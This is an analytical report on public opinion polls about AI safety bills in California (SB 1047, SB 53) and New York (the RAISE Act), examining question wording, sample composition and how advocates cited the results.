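The most one-sided questions can be used to estimate how many people's answers could change with the wording. In the Chamber's poll, 28 percent supported the bill even after a hostile description. In the national YouGov poll for Economic Security Project Action, which used the supporters' wording, 12 percent opposed it. If those two groups would have answered the same way whatever the description, about 60 percent of voters were open to persuasion or had no opinion. The estimate is crude because it combines a Californian sample with a national one, and because some of the 28 percent may have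 liked the idea of fining AI companies.

The joint poll is a better test of how firmly people held their views, because the same respondents answered every question. The bill's lead shrank as they heard more from the other side but never disappeared, so they did prefer the bill, though not firmly. Many people in AIPI's July poll were unsure how their legislators should vote, which also suggests that opinions were weakly held.

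The Chamber's result doesn't show that a real campaign would have turned voters against the bill, either. Its respondents heard only the opponents' case and answered immediately, whereas in a campaign supporters would have replied. A bigger problem for the comparison with SB 53 is that people seem to have known little about SB 1047. Voters who did not know what SB 1047 required could not notice that SB 53 required less unless a pollster told them.

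## What voters said about narrowing SB 1047

In early August 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the Assembly, AIPI polled Californians on changes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted in the bill. Anthropic had argued that a narrower bill could win broader support. Respondents rejected every change AIPI asked about, though Anthropic could fairly have objected to how AIPI described some of the changes.

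### What Anthropic wanted

Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee in a letter on 23 July that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if the legislature adopted a list of amendments. It endorsed what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that large developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. It blamed much of the opposition on the rest of the bill.

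Anthropic's main objection was that the July text would let the state seek large penalties from a company whose safety plan fell short of the required standard, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this was premature because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety plan had taken months to draft and was still ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product launch. A new state agency with no experience of building these models could easily require the wrong things.

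Anthropic proposed that companies write their own plans and that the state penalise them for failing to publish or follow a plan, for lying about it, or for creating an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal. It argued that a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

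SB 53 looks a lot like this proposal without the liability provisions. Its 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents is the one Anthropic suggested in July 2024 to replace SB 1047's 72-hour deadline.

### What AIPI asked

AIPI surveyed 1,000 California voters online, in English, on 4 and 5 August, with a stated margin of error of 4.9 points. It reported that 65 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 62 percent among independents and 57 percent among Republicans.

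Support was 6 points higher and opposition 5 points higher than in AIPI's July poll, because the share who took neither side fell from 22 percent to about 10 percent. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 75 percent in July and 72 percent in August. The party gap shrank from 27 points to 15, but that 12-point change has a margin of error of about 16 points, assuming the same party shares as before.

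Seventy percent of respondents agreed most with supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while 16 percent agreed most with opponents' arguments about innovation and fearmongering. AIPI also asked about specific changes to the bill, and says respondents heard arguments for and against. The table follows the wording in AIPI's announcement, which paraphrases the questions, and adds what later happened to each idea.

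| Change | In favour | Against | August 2024 amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bill less strict, because it goes too far and may chill innovation | 23% | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| Hold companies liable only after catastrophic harm, instead of enforcing standards beforehand | 17% | 69% | Partly: penalties require harm or imminent risk | No liability provision, but fines without harm |
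| Protect only direct employees who report breaches of the safety plan, not contractors or wider safety concerns | 17% | 69% | Slightly: lighter duties for contractors | Contractors excluded |
| Remove the Frontier Model Division, the proposed new regulator | 16% | 56% | Yes | No such body |
| Let companies redact their public safety plans | 25% | 51% | Yes | Yes |

AIPI's announcement says Anthropic was lobbying against the bill's passage, which is a harsh description of an offer to support it if amended. The liability question has a similar problem. Few people would choose waiting for a catastrophe over enforcing safety standards first, but Anthropic had not proposed simply waiting. Its version still let the state act against a company that ignored its own plan or put the public in imminent danger. Some of the 69 percent might have been content with that if AIPI had told them.

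According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the earlier text had developers send their full plans to the Frontier Model Division, and the August amendments added the duty to publish them. Anthropic had suggested replacing that filing with a published version, "redacted as appropriate", which would have given the state less information but the public more. Poll respondents who objected to redactions may have wrongly thought they were defending public access that the bill already guaranteed.

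AIPI described the whistleblower proposal more accurately, but its announcement doesn't include Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic feared that the broad wording would encourage leaks of trade secrets that had little to do with catastrophic risk. It also said the contractor rules could cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors, and that existing labour law would still protect employees. Voters might well have preferred broad protection anyway. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of that bill. This change was in line with Anthropic's position.

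Ten days after the poll, Wiener announced amendments that included several of the changes respondents had rejected. On 21 August, in a second letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own version, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs. Anthropic still had concerns, including the compulsory audits and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

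Support barely changed after the amendments, though it should have fallen if voters cared about these details as much as their answers suggest. In the September poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, support was 3 points lower than in August overall and 4 points lower in each party group, while opposition was the same. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. AIPI had also reworded the main question, so the two polls aren't directly comparable, but there is no sign that narrowing the bill won voters over or put them off, and most of them probably didn't know about it.

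### Support for separate provisions

AIPI's July and August polls also asked about individual parts of SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the July results gives figures by party for eight provisions. AIPI's announcement of the August poll gives overall support figures for four of them.

| Provision | July support | July oppose | Democrats, July | Independents, July | Republicans, July | Party gap, July | August support |
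|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures for advanced models | 74% | 5% | 83% | 66% | 66% | 17 | 83% |
| Cybersecurity, testing and risk management | 73% | 9% | 83% | 61% | 66% | 17 | 83% |
| Emergency shutdown capability | 73% | 6% | 79% | 67% | 70% | 9 | 82% |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | 80% | 60% | 63% | 17 | 80% |
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | 67% | 11% | 75% | 59% | 59% | 16 | |
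| Cloud companies track who builds models | 59% | 11% | 70% | 47% | 49% | 21 | |
| Public cloud computing platform | 54% | 11% | 64% | 43% | 46% | 18 | |
| Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 68% | 43% | 36% | 32 | |

(The AI Policy Institute's press release for the July poll gave 73 percent for testing. That is the figure for shutdown capability. The full results have 67 percent for testing.)

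Support for the four provisions that both polls asked about rose by 9 or 10 points within a month, but this is probably the same effect as on the main question. About a fifth of respondents in July were unsure about each provision. If that share fell to 10 percent in August and the ratio of support to opposition stayed the same, support would be about 84 percent for safety measures and 80 percent for liability, almost exactly what AIPI found.

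Liability was the main provision that SB 53 dropped, and it was nearly as popular as safety measures, 4 points behind in July and 3 in August. The new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, was much less popular, especially with Republicans. Only 36 percent of them supported it, compared with 63 percent for liability. The same people answered both questions, so a 27-point difference is very unlikely to be chance. A legislator who wanted to win over Republican voters would have started by removing the division, which Wiener did in August 2024, a year before SB 53.

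The other cuts don't follow the polling either. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, although that requirement had the smallest gap between the parties of the eight and only 6 percent of respondents opposed it. The bill kept a version of the public computing platform, which was second from bottom.

In July, AIPI also asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. Sixty percent said just right, 25 percent said not aggressive enough and 14 percent said too aggressive. Among Republicans, 23 percent said too aggressive and 23 percent said not aggressive enough. AIPI offered no "not sure" option on this question, so people who were unsure probably chose "just right."

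### What dropping liability could have gained

In the July poll, 20 percent of respondents opposed the bill but only 9 percent opposed liability for catastrophic harm. So at least 11 percent opposed the bill while supporting liability or being unsure about it. Among Republicans, 33 percent opposed the bill and 12 percent opposed liability, so at least 21 percent were in that position. Most of the bill's opponents must therefore have had another reason for opposing it, or not have connected their reason with liability.

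If everyone who opposed liability also opposed the bill, and would have switched sides had Wiener removed the liability rules, support would have risen from 59 to 68 percent overall and from 44 to 56 percent among Republicans. Some people who were unsure about liability might have switched too. But the real gain would almost certainly have been much smaller, because many people who dislike liability rules for AI companies also dislike other rules for them. Some of the 70 percent who supported liability might also have lost interest in a bill without it.

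An earlier poll suggests that liability may affect voters' support slightly more. In October 2023, the AI Policy Institute and Encode Justice surveyed 1,105 Californians about SB 294, Wiener's first attempt at an AI safety bill. The institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* reported that 74 percent wanted compulsory testing of powerful models and 7 percent were against it, while 63 percent wanted companies held liable for harm from their technologies and 14 percent were against that. Support for liability was 11 points lower than support for testing, perhaps because the liability question covered any harm and not just catastrophes.

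All these figures probably overstate the support liability would have in a campaign. AIPI asked about "catastrophic harms caused by their models", and it is hard to say that a company should not pay for a catastrophe it caused. The dispute was about who should pay when a criminal misuses a model, and how fear of such lawsuits would affect the industry. The separate questions included no drawbacks for any provision, and none of the opponents' arguments earlier in the July poll were specific to liability.

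Agreement bias may have raised the numbers further, but people did not simply say yes to everything, since the Frontier Model Division got less support than the rest. The wording may also explain some of the ranking, because the questions on safety measures, shutdown and liability all mentioned a danger or an emergency, while the question on the new division mentioned only compliance.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute (AIPI) national survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, shows how much support for a policy can depend on the alternative. Support for banning local data centres was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent when it was data centres with safeguards. AIPI did not ask its 2024 respondents to choose between SB 1047 with liability and a version that relied on published plans and fines.

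Polling about immunity doesn't fill that gap. In 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for some catastrophes, and Anthropic opposed it (Fortune, 2026). Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, as saying that 90 percent of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But SB 53 gives developers no exemption. It leaves ordinary negligence law unchanged, which is a much less provocative proposal to ask voters about.

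Even an accurate measure of support for each provision would not predict support for a whole bill. In AIPI's August 2024 poll, 80 percent of respondents supported the liability provision and slightly more supported each of the other three provisions listed, but 65 percent supported SB 1047, which contained all four. At least 15 percent of respondents therefore supported the liability provision but not the bill. AIPI did not report asking half the sample about the bill with liability and the other half about the bill without it, so we don't know whether removing the provision would have changed those respondents' minds.

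## The Beacon Research poll on the RAISE Act in New York

The best-known polling figure on New York's RAISE Act is that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it. It comes from an online Beacon Research poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted between 15 and 20 May 2025, in which 8 percent were opposed. Most respondents clearly liked the bill as Beacon presented it. But Beacon did not publish the question, and the only available description of what it asked about matches poorly with the law Hochul eventually signed.

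### What Beacon Research published

Shelter (2025) announced the results in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* on 9 June, three days before the legislature passed the bill. Matthew Shelter heads Beacon Research, and his article appeared on Empire Report, a New York political news site, with the label "sponsored content", which normally means someone paid to place it. Shelter didn't name a client for the poll, print the question or link to full results, and none of these appears to be public. Polling firms seldom pay for a thousand interviews about a pending bill themselves, so an unknown sponsor probably commissioned this poll.

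Beacon is an established firm and the Democratic half of the two-party team that runs the Fox News Poll. Fox News (2025) reported that for a September 2025 survey of New York City, the team picked names at random from the voter file and interviewed about three quarters of respondents by phone. The RAISE Act poll was entirely online, and Shelter did not explain how Beacon found its respondents. Instead of a margin of error, he gave a "credibility interval" of 3.5 points. Pollsters mostly use that term for samples not drawn at random, so these voters probably came from an opt-in panel.

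Shelter has also worked for years with the campaign committee of the Democrats who control the New York Assembly, where Democrat Alex Bores sponsored the bill. This relationship helps explain the tone of the article, which told legislators that voters would reward them for supporting the bill, but it is not evidence that the committee paid for the poll.

Support was 87 percent among Democrats, 82 percent among Republicans and 71 percent among unaffiliated voters. The 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 6 points if the sample had the same party shares as the state. Support among unaffiliated voters was 11 points lower than among Republicans, but Shelter described support as "broad and deep" and did not comment on the difference.

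He put more emphasis on another result, that 64 percent would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act and 4 percent less likely. Questions like this are poor predictors of votes. They mention one issue and no opponent, and respondents who have just endorsed a bill can hardly say they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supports it. Candidates also face people who argue against them. In November 2025, a $100 million super PAC funded by venture capital firms and AI companies announced that its first target would be Bores's campaign for Congress, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025).

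### What respondents were probably judging

Shelter wrote that the bill would require companies developing the most advanced AI systems to test for catastrophic risks, such as disruption to the power grid or automated crime, before releasing their products. If the tests found serious threats, companies would have to add reasonable safeguards or the Attorney General would hold them accountable.

This summary is very close to the wording David Binder Research used to ask Californians about SB 1047 a year earlier. Both mention tests before release, damage to a power grid, "reasonable safeguards" and the Attorney General, in nearly the same order. Somebody may well have reused the wording. Shelter could also have written the summary for his article and asked something different in the poll, but the summary is the best available guide to what respondents heard.

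If Beacon did use that description, its respondents were judging a law on safety testing. The description doesn't mention published safety plans or incident reports, which the bill's Senate sponsor put first in his own publicity. It also omits the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a stricter measure than a duty to add reasonable safeguards.

The bill was also still changing when Beacon polled in mid-May. Bores told Tech Brew that he published the first version in March, after two rounds of comments from the major developers, and amended it in May and again in June. These changes are one reason to publish the poll question, so that readers can see which version of the bill it described.

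Shelter's description also gave no reason to oppose the bill, though opponents had several. The AI Alliance Association, an industry group, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products, according to a June report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The industry group also predicted that the bill would curb open-source development and that companies would probably not offer their advanced models in New York. American Innovators Network's *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY* argued that paperwork would burden small companies most and that every startup would eventually pass the $100 million threshold, because the bill counted training costs over a company's whole life. The last claim is exaggerated, because the bill applied only to companies that had also trained a frontier model, and most startups never will. But voters would hear arguments like it in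 a campaign, and a balanced question would have included one.

Another of Beacon's results suggests that the support was fairly soft. Sixty percent of respondents believed the RAISE Act would make families safer, and 9 percent thought it would not. At least 24 percent therefore supported the bill without saying it would make families safer. They may have thought it would make no difference, been unsure, or supported it for other reasons.

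### Do the figures add up?

Even when a pollster doesn't publish full results, readers can check whether the group figures are consistent with the total, because the total is an average of the groups weighted by their size. Unaffiliated voters were much less supportive than other voters, so a larger share of them in the sample should lower the total.

Warren County has posted the state's enrolment figures for February 2025. Of New York's active registered voters, 47.5 percent were Democrats, 22.9 percent were Republicans, 25.1 percent had chosen no party and 4.5 percent belonged to small parties. Leaving the small parties aside for a moment, there were about 67 Democrats for every 33 Republicans. At that ratio, support among Democrats and Republicans together was

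0.67 × 87 + 0.33 × 82 = 85.4 percent

If *u* is the unaffiliated share of the sample, an overall figure of 84 percent requires

85.4 × (1 − *u*) + 71 × *u* = 84

This gives *u* = 1.4 / 14.4, or about 10 percent, well under half the real share.

Rounding could put each published figure off by up to half a point. If all the errors lowered the estimate of the unaffiliated share, the true share could be as high as 16 or 17 percent. If small parties also made up 4.5 percent of the sample and all their members supported the bill, it could reach 21 percent, which is still below 25 percent. Using the real enrolment shares instead would give overall support of 81 or 82 percent.

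The table repeats this second calculation for Beacon's figures by race and region, using population shares from a Siena College Research Institute (2025) poll of 805 registered voters that ended the day Beacon's poll began.

| Breakdown | Support in Beacon's poll | Share of registered voters | Overall support implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats 87%, Republicans 82%, unaffiliated 71% | 47.5%, 22.9%, 25.1% | 81–82% |
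| Race | White 90%, Black 97%, Hispanic 79% | 67%, 15%, 11% | 90% |
| Region | New York City 87%, suburbs 82%, upstate 83% | 39%, 26%, 35% | 84% |

The regional figures match the 84 percent total exactly. The figures by race are too high for that total, by more than the figures by party are too low. White, Black and Hispanic voters make up about 93 percent of Siena's sample, and together they would have supported the bill by 90 percent. For the total to be 84 percent, support among the remaining 7 percent of voters, many of them Asian American, would have to be about 7 percent, or about 20 percent with the most favourable rounding, which isn't believable for a bill that every other group liked.

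The party mismatch could have innocent explanations. Many pollsters ask independents which party they lean towards and count them with that party. This commonly leaves only about a tenth of the sample as independents, roughly the share that would make Beacon's figures consistent. Asking people how they think of themselves, without reassigning the leaners, would not explain the mismatch. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) gives 44 percent Democrats, 27 percent Republicans and 26 percent independents among the state's registered voters, and those shares imply 81 percent support. Beacon might instead have weighted the total but not the breakdowns, or ended up with too few unaffiliated voters.

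The figures by race are harder to explain, most likely because one of them is wrong. If white support was really about 82 percent, for example, the figures would be consistent. But the mistake could be elsewhere, and only the full results would show where it is.

Beacon's other headline result, Hochul's approval rating, provides a rough check on the sample. Shelter reported that voters approved of her performance by 54 percent to 41, which he called a jump. Siena found 50 percent to 46 and described her ratings as "little changed" in its release. Both polls found 70 percent approval among Democrats. A Beacon sample with too many Democrats would produce this pattern, but with polls of this size, the 4-point difference in approval could also be chance.

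These problems have little effect on the 84 percent figure. Democrats and Republicans gave such similar answers that a surplus of Democrats would barely change the total, and correcting the unaffiliated share lowers it by 2 or 3 points. The breakdowns by group are less reliable. Without knowing how Beacon defined and weighted the groups, readers can't safely rely on the 97 percent support among Black voters or compare unaffiliated New Yorkers with independents in another poll.

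### What independent pollsters asked instead

No independent pollster appears to have asked New Yorkers about the RAISE Act. Less than two weeks after the bill passed, the Siena College Research Institute surveyed 800 registered voters about legislation from the end of the session. Its *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) reports results for five bills, none of them the RAISE Act.

Two of the five are loosely related to it, however. Voters backed requiring state agencies to disclose their use of AI by 77 percent to 10, with support from 80 percent of Democrats, 75 percent of independents and 70 percent of Republicans. They also backed giving the Attorney General more power to sue businesses over unfair or abusive practices, but by a smaller margin, 65 percent to 17. Democrats supported that by 80 percent to 9 and Republicans by 46 percent to 33, a 34-point gap in support.

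The disclosure bill concerned the government's own use of AI, so its result is weak evidence about support for rules on developers. The second result is harder to reconcile with Beacon's 82 percent among Republicans, because Shelter's description relied on the Attorney General for enforcement. Perhaps Republicans care less about who enforces a rule when the danger is a failing power grid, or perhaps most of the question described the danger and only a few words covered enforcement.

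Support above 80 percent is not suspicious in itself. Siena College Research Institute's May poll found that voters supported making subscriptions easy to cancel by 82 percent to 5, with 76 percent of Republicans in favour. Siena had no stake in the answer, but its question didn't mention any drawbacks either. A requirement that sounds sensible and appears to have no downside for the respondent can easily get this much support, and Beacon's result is best read as showing that voters saw the RAISE Act that way.

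The Beacon Research poll does not show that New Yorkers are hostile to AI. Siena Research Institute surveyed 810 residents in March 2026 for *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* and found that 43 percent thought the disadvantages of AI were too great, while 37 percent thought the advantages outweighed them. Two thirds used chatbots, and 44 percent did so at least weekly. Men were positive about AI by 49 percent to 37, and women were negative by 49 percent to 27. New York City residents leaned towards the advantages, and upstate residents leaned strongly towards the disadvantages.

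Siena Research Institute (2026) found that Republicans saw more advantages than disadvantages in AI, by 46 percent to 31. Democrats leaned slightly the other way, by 44 percent to 39, and independents and members of small parties were the most negative, by 49 percent to 29. Yet unaffiliated voters were the least supportive of the RAISE Act in Beacon's poll, when they should have been the most supportive if support simply reflected worry about AI. This is only a hint, because the two surveys were ten months apart, one of them included people who can't vote, and Siena didn't ask about regulation. Distrust of government might explain the difference, since a person can dislike AI and still doubt that the state will regulate it well.

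### How campaigners used the figure

After the legislature passed the bill, campaigners cited the 84 percent figure in petitions asking Hochul to sign it. The introduction to Care2's petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* repeats Shelter's description of the bill almost word for word, but changes his claim to say that 84 percent of New Yorkers support "the bill's goals". This wording is more careful than Shelter's headline, because people can support the goal of preventing catastrophes without supporting a particular law.

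The letter below the introduction is less careful. It tells Hochul that the bill "simply requires" the largest developers to publish and follow basic safety protocols and report major incidents, and then cites the 84 percent, though neither requirement is in Shelter's description. Another version of the petition on Care2, with the subject line "Don't Water Down the RAISE Act", asks her to keep the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass death or enormous damage, and also cites the 84 percent. So campaigners used the same poll result to support both a light disclosure law and a ban on unsafe releases, and Beacon may not have asked about either.

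The more prominent appeals that autumn did not use the poll. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) compared the bill to building codes and asbestos inspections. Wayne Spence leads the Public Employees Federation, a union. On 12 December, more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter that Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, helped organise. The parents wrote about children harmed by chatbots and social media. They said that the bill relied on "transparency rather than prescriptive mandates", although they had earlier praised its requirement to hold back a dangerous model.

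The day before, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) had reported that Hochul was seeking the rewrite modelled on SB 53. The sponsors' announcement of the signing, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), emphasises detailed public safety plans, 72-hour incident reports and the new state office, and does not mention the poll.

Citing the 84 percent as support for the final law therefore overlooks a substantial change. As Shelter described it, the bill required a company to add reasonable safeguards if its tests found a serious threat. The agreed terms, like SB 53, set no minimum standard for safeguards. In December, the sponsors mostly celebrated provisions that Shelter had left out in June. New Yorkers might like those provisions just as much, since plans and incident reports are also easy to agree with, but Beacon's published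 results don't show whether they do.

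## What Californians were asked in 2025 about the requirements in SB 53

Beacon Research asked New Yorkers about the RAISE Act by name, but no one appears to have published a statewide California poll in 2025 that named SB 53 or described the whole bill. The closest substitutes are two general surveys about AI. In one, 77 percent of adults agreed that government should require safety tests and a detailed plan to prevent harm. In the other, 70 percent preferred strong laws to trusting companies. Supporters of SB 53 could reasonably welcome both results, but neither question describes the law very closely.

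### The missing poll

Encode, an SB 53 sponsor then called Encode Justice, helped run the 2023 poll on SB 294, and Economic Security Project Action, the national affiliate of another sponsor, paid for the YouGov poll on SB 1047. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener announced that polls had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for it. But his *What They Are Saying*, issued in September 2025 while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, quotes eight endorsements but no polls.

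Opponents don't seem to have polled on the bill either. The poll in the California Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Business Issues and Legislative Guide* is the Chamber's annual poll from 2024, on how voters feel about living in California.

The likeliest explanation is that the fight over SB 53 was much quieter. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, records that the state Senate had passed an early version by 37 votes to 0. Transformer reported that companies were mostly taking their complaints to Wiener's office and not to the opinion pages. They said that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. A balanced question about SB 53 would have included some of those arguments. (A sponsor or a company may also have polled privately and kept the result.)

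### The Carnegie survey

YouGov interviewed 1,601 Californian adults online between 27 June and 24 July 2025 for the Carnegie California AI Survey. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank focused mainly on international affairs, calls it the broadest statewide survey on AI to date. The stated margin of error is 3.4 points, about the same as for a random sample of 830 people.

On 9 July, during the fieldwork, Senator Scott Wiener added the requirements for the largest developers to publish their safety plans, as described in his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Until then, SB 53 had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Few respondents are likely to have noticed the change. Carnegie published the results on 9 October, ten days after Newsom signed the law, so they played no part in the public campaign for it.

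Carnegie had an interest in the survey's results, though it was not campaigning for SB 53. Its president co-led Newsom's working group on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out that group's recommendations ten days before the interviews began. Its co-author Ian Klaus led the survey, and Scott Singer, another co-author, advised on it. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funded the survey, and its chief executive later praised SB 53 in Wiener's announcement. These people had reasons to hope that the public liked the working group's ideas, but they also published a result unfavourable to SB 53, the 45 percent support for a public computing cluster.

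| What Carnegie asked about | In favour | Closest part of SB 53 | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should require safety tests and a detailed plan to prevent harm | 77% | Large developers publish and follow a safety plan | The law sets no tests of its own and covers only catastrophic risk |
| Protection for whistleblowers who report breaches of the law | 79% | Protection for employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act | The law protects fewer people, but covers dangers that break no law |
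| A public computing cluster | 45% | CalCompute, a planned public cluster | Few |

The first question combines testing with planning, so the 77 percent figure doesn't show how many people wanted each. Someone who wanted testing but thought written plans were worthless would probably still have agreed. This matters because SB 53 is mostly about plans and leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

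The question doesn't mention publication, the most distinctive feature of SB 53. Its wording would fit a law that made companies file confidential plans with a regulator just as well. It also fits SB 1047, and in one respect fits it better, because that bill would have required developers to test their models before release. The 77 percent result is therefore evidence that Californians wanted some regulation of this kind, but it doesn't show that they preferred the narrower SB 53. Agreement bias may also have raised the figure, since Carnegie reports it as agreement with a proposal.

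### Whistleblowers, computing power and incident reports

Support for whistleblower protection was slightly higher at 79 percent, with 86 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans in favour. If the sample was 40 percent Democratic and 25 percent Republican, the margin of error on the 2-point gap between the parties is about 6 points, so their support was effectively equal.

Support was higher in each party than in the whole sample, so it must have been well below the total among everyone else. If people outside the two parties made up between a quarter and two fifths of the sample, their support was roughly 60 to 70 percent. Beacon found the same pattern in New York, where unaffiliated voters supported the RAISE Act least. People who belong to neither party often follow politics less, so many of these Californians may have had no opinion.

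Carnegie asked about reporting companies that break the law, for which California employees already had some protection under general labour law. SB 53 adds protection for certain employees who warn of a catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law. A respondent who thinks an engineer should be free to report a crime may be less sure about an engineer who discloses a lawful product decision because it seems too risky.

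The law also protects fewer people than the question might suggest. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In AIPI's August 2024 poll, 69 percent rejected protecting only direct employees. The 79 percent therefore measures support for the principle of whistleblower protection, and some of those supporters would probably have wanted more than SB 53 provides.

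The Carnegie question closest to the law was about a public computing cluster, through which the state would provide computing power to researchers and startups that can't afford their own. It also received the least support, at 45 percent, which is below half by more than the margin of error, and the parties were divided. People who follow legislation found the cluster one of the easiest parts of the bill to accept. Transformer called CalCompute, as the cluster is known, uncontroversial, though probably unfeasible, and the version of the bill that passed the Senate with no votes against already included it. The public was less enthusiastic, perhaps because a computing cluster sounds like something taxpayers would pay for, whereas companies would pay for safety plans.

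None of these three questions was about incident reporting. The nearest equivalent was in the other survey's research, where participants wanted companies to track and report job losses and environmental effects. Those are ordinary consequences of AI, not incidents like stolen models or a loss of control. Californians might have supported incident reporting at least as readily as whistleblower protection, but that is only a guess.

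### Enforceable law or voluntary standards

TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) comes from an online survey of 1,400 adults conducted from 29 April to 8 May 2025, two months before SB 53 became a transparency bill. TechEquity is an advocacy group, and Bennett lists TechEquity Action among SB 53's supporters. The MacArthur Foundation supported the study, according to its own *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*. The survey is therefore a commissioned poll, although its main subjects were jobs, privacy and discrimination.

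The sample had a core of 1,000 people plus extra Black, Asian American and "tech-savvy" adults, and these groups were weighted back to their share of the population. "Tech-savvy" meant registered voters who followed the news closely, took part in politics and posted about it online, whether or not they worked in technology. TechEquity gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, which is the figure for a random sample of 1,000 and apparently doesn't account for weighting.

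*California AI Compass*, by Diffusion, the research firm that ran the study, gives the fullest account of the relevant question. Seventy percent of respondents said that voluntary guidelines aren't enough and that strong laws should force companies to make AI safe and secure, while 18 percent said that companies should be trusted to innovate responsibly without government interference. Because respondents chose between two statements, agreement bias is less of a problem here than in Carnegie's question.

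The published summaries word this finding differently, however. TechEquity describes the same 70 percent as wanting strong laws to make AI "fair", and elsewhere as wanting safeguards against "the most common harms". SB 53 is about rare disasters and has little to do with fairness, so it fits Diffusion's version much better than either of TechEquity's.

Even Diffusion's version leaves out the approach SB 53 takes. Several large developers had already promised to test their models and publish safety plans. Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", so companies still write their own rules but can be fined for breaking them. Someone who wants strong laws might see that as the right change, or as little more than self-regulation.

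At least some Californians would apparently have wanted a stronger law. In *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, Daniel Stone (2025), who led the study, writes that the most worried groups rejected voluntary standards outright because they thought the profit motive fatally compromised such standards. One focus group participant complained that companies keep breaking the law when doing so earns them more than the fine. That complaint applies fairly directly to SB 53, whose maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. Two focus groups are too few to show how common the participant's view was.

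The dispute in Sacramento was also narrower than a choice between law and trust in companies. Transformer reported that in August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Companies would still have had to accept some outside commitments, but not California's. TechEquity's poll did not offer that option, and some of the 70 percent might have found it reasonable.

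### Who wanted strong laws

Diffusion sorted respondents into five groups by their values and feelings about AI. The names are the firm's own.

| Group | Share of adults | More excited than concerned about AI | Want strong laws | Trust companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 68% | 70% | 24% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 12% | 81% | 9% |
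| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 2% | 82% | 6% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | about 18% | 69% | 17% |

Weighted by group size, these figures average 70 percent for strong laws and 18 percent for trusting companies. They match the published totals, unlike Beacon's breakdowns by party and race.

People who worried about AI were clearly more likely to support strong laws, but worry wasn't necessary for that support. The Hopeful Regulators were nearly as excited about AI as the Market Optimists and still wanted strong laws by almost three to one. The size of these differences deserves some caution because Diffusion built the groups from attitudes to AI.

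Diffusion calls support for strong laws bipartisan, but the party figures it quotes are for a different question, on who will gain from AI. Sixty-four percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans expected the wealthiest households and corporations to gain most. These figures are poor evidence that the parties are close on regulation, because people who agree about who will gain can still disagree about what the state should do.

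Carnegie's survey sampled adults rather than voters, a weakness this survey helps address. Diffusion published some results both for all 1,400 adults and for the 1,248 registered voters among them. Support for civil rights protections was 73 percent among adults and 75 percent among registered voters, and trust in the state government to control AI was 35 and 36 percent. Among registered voters, support for strong laws was lowest in the Sacramento region, at 63 percent, and was at least 72 percent in every other region. Sacramento makes up 12 percent of the sample, so support among all registered voters must have been at least about 71 percent.

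These small differences suggest that Carnegie would have found similar results among registered voters. They can't prove it, because 89 percent of Diffusion's respondents were registered, so registered voters' answers were bound to be close to those of the full sample. Several of the 2024 polls sampled likely voters, who are a narrower group than registered voters.

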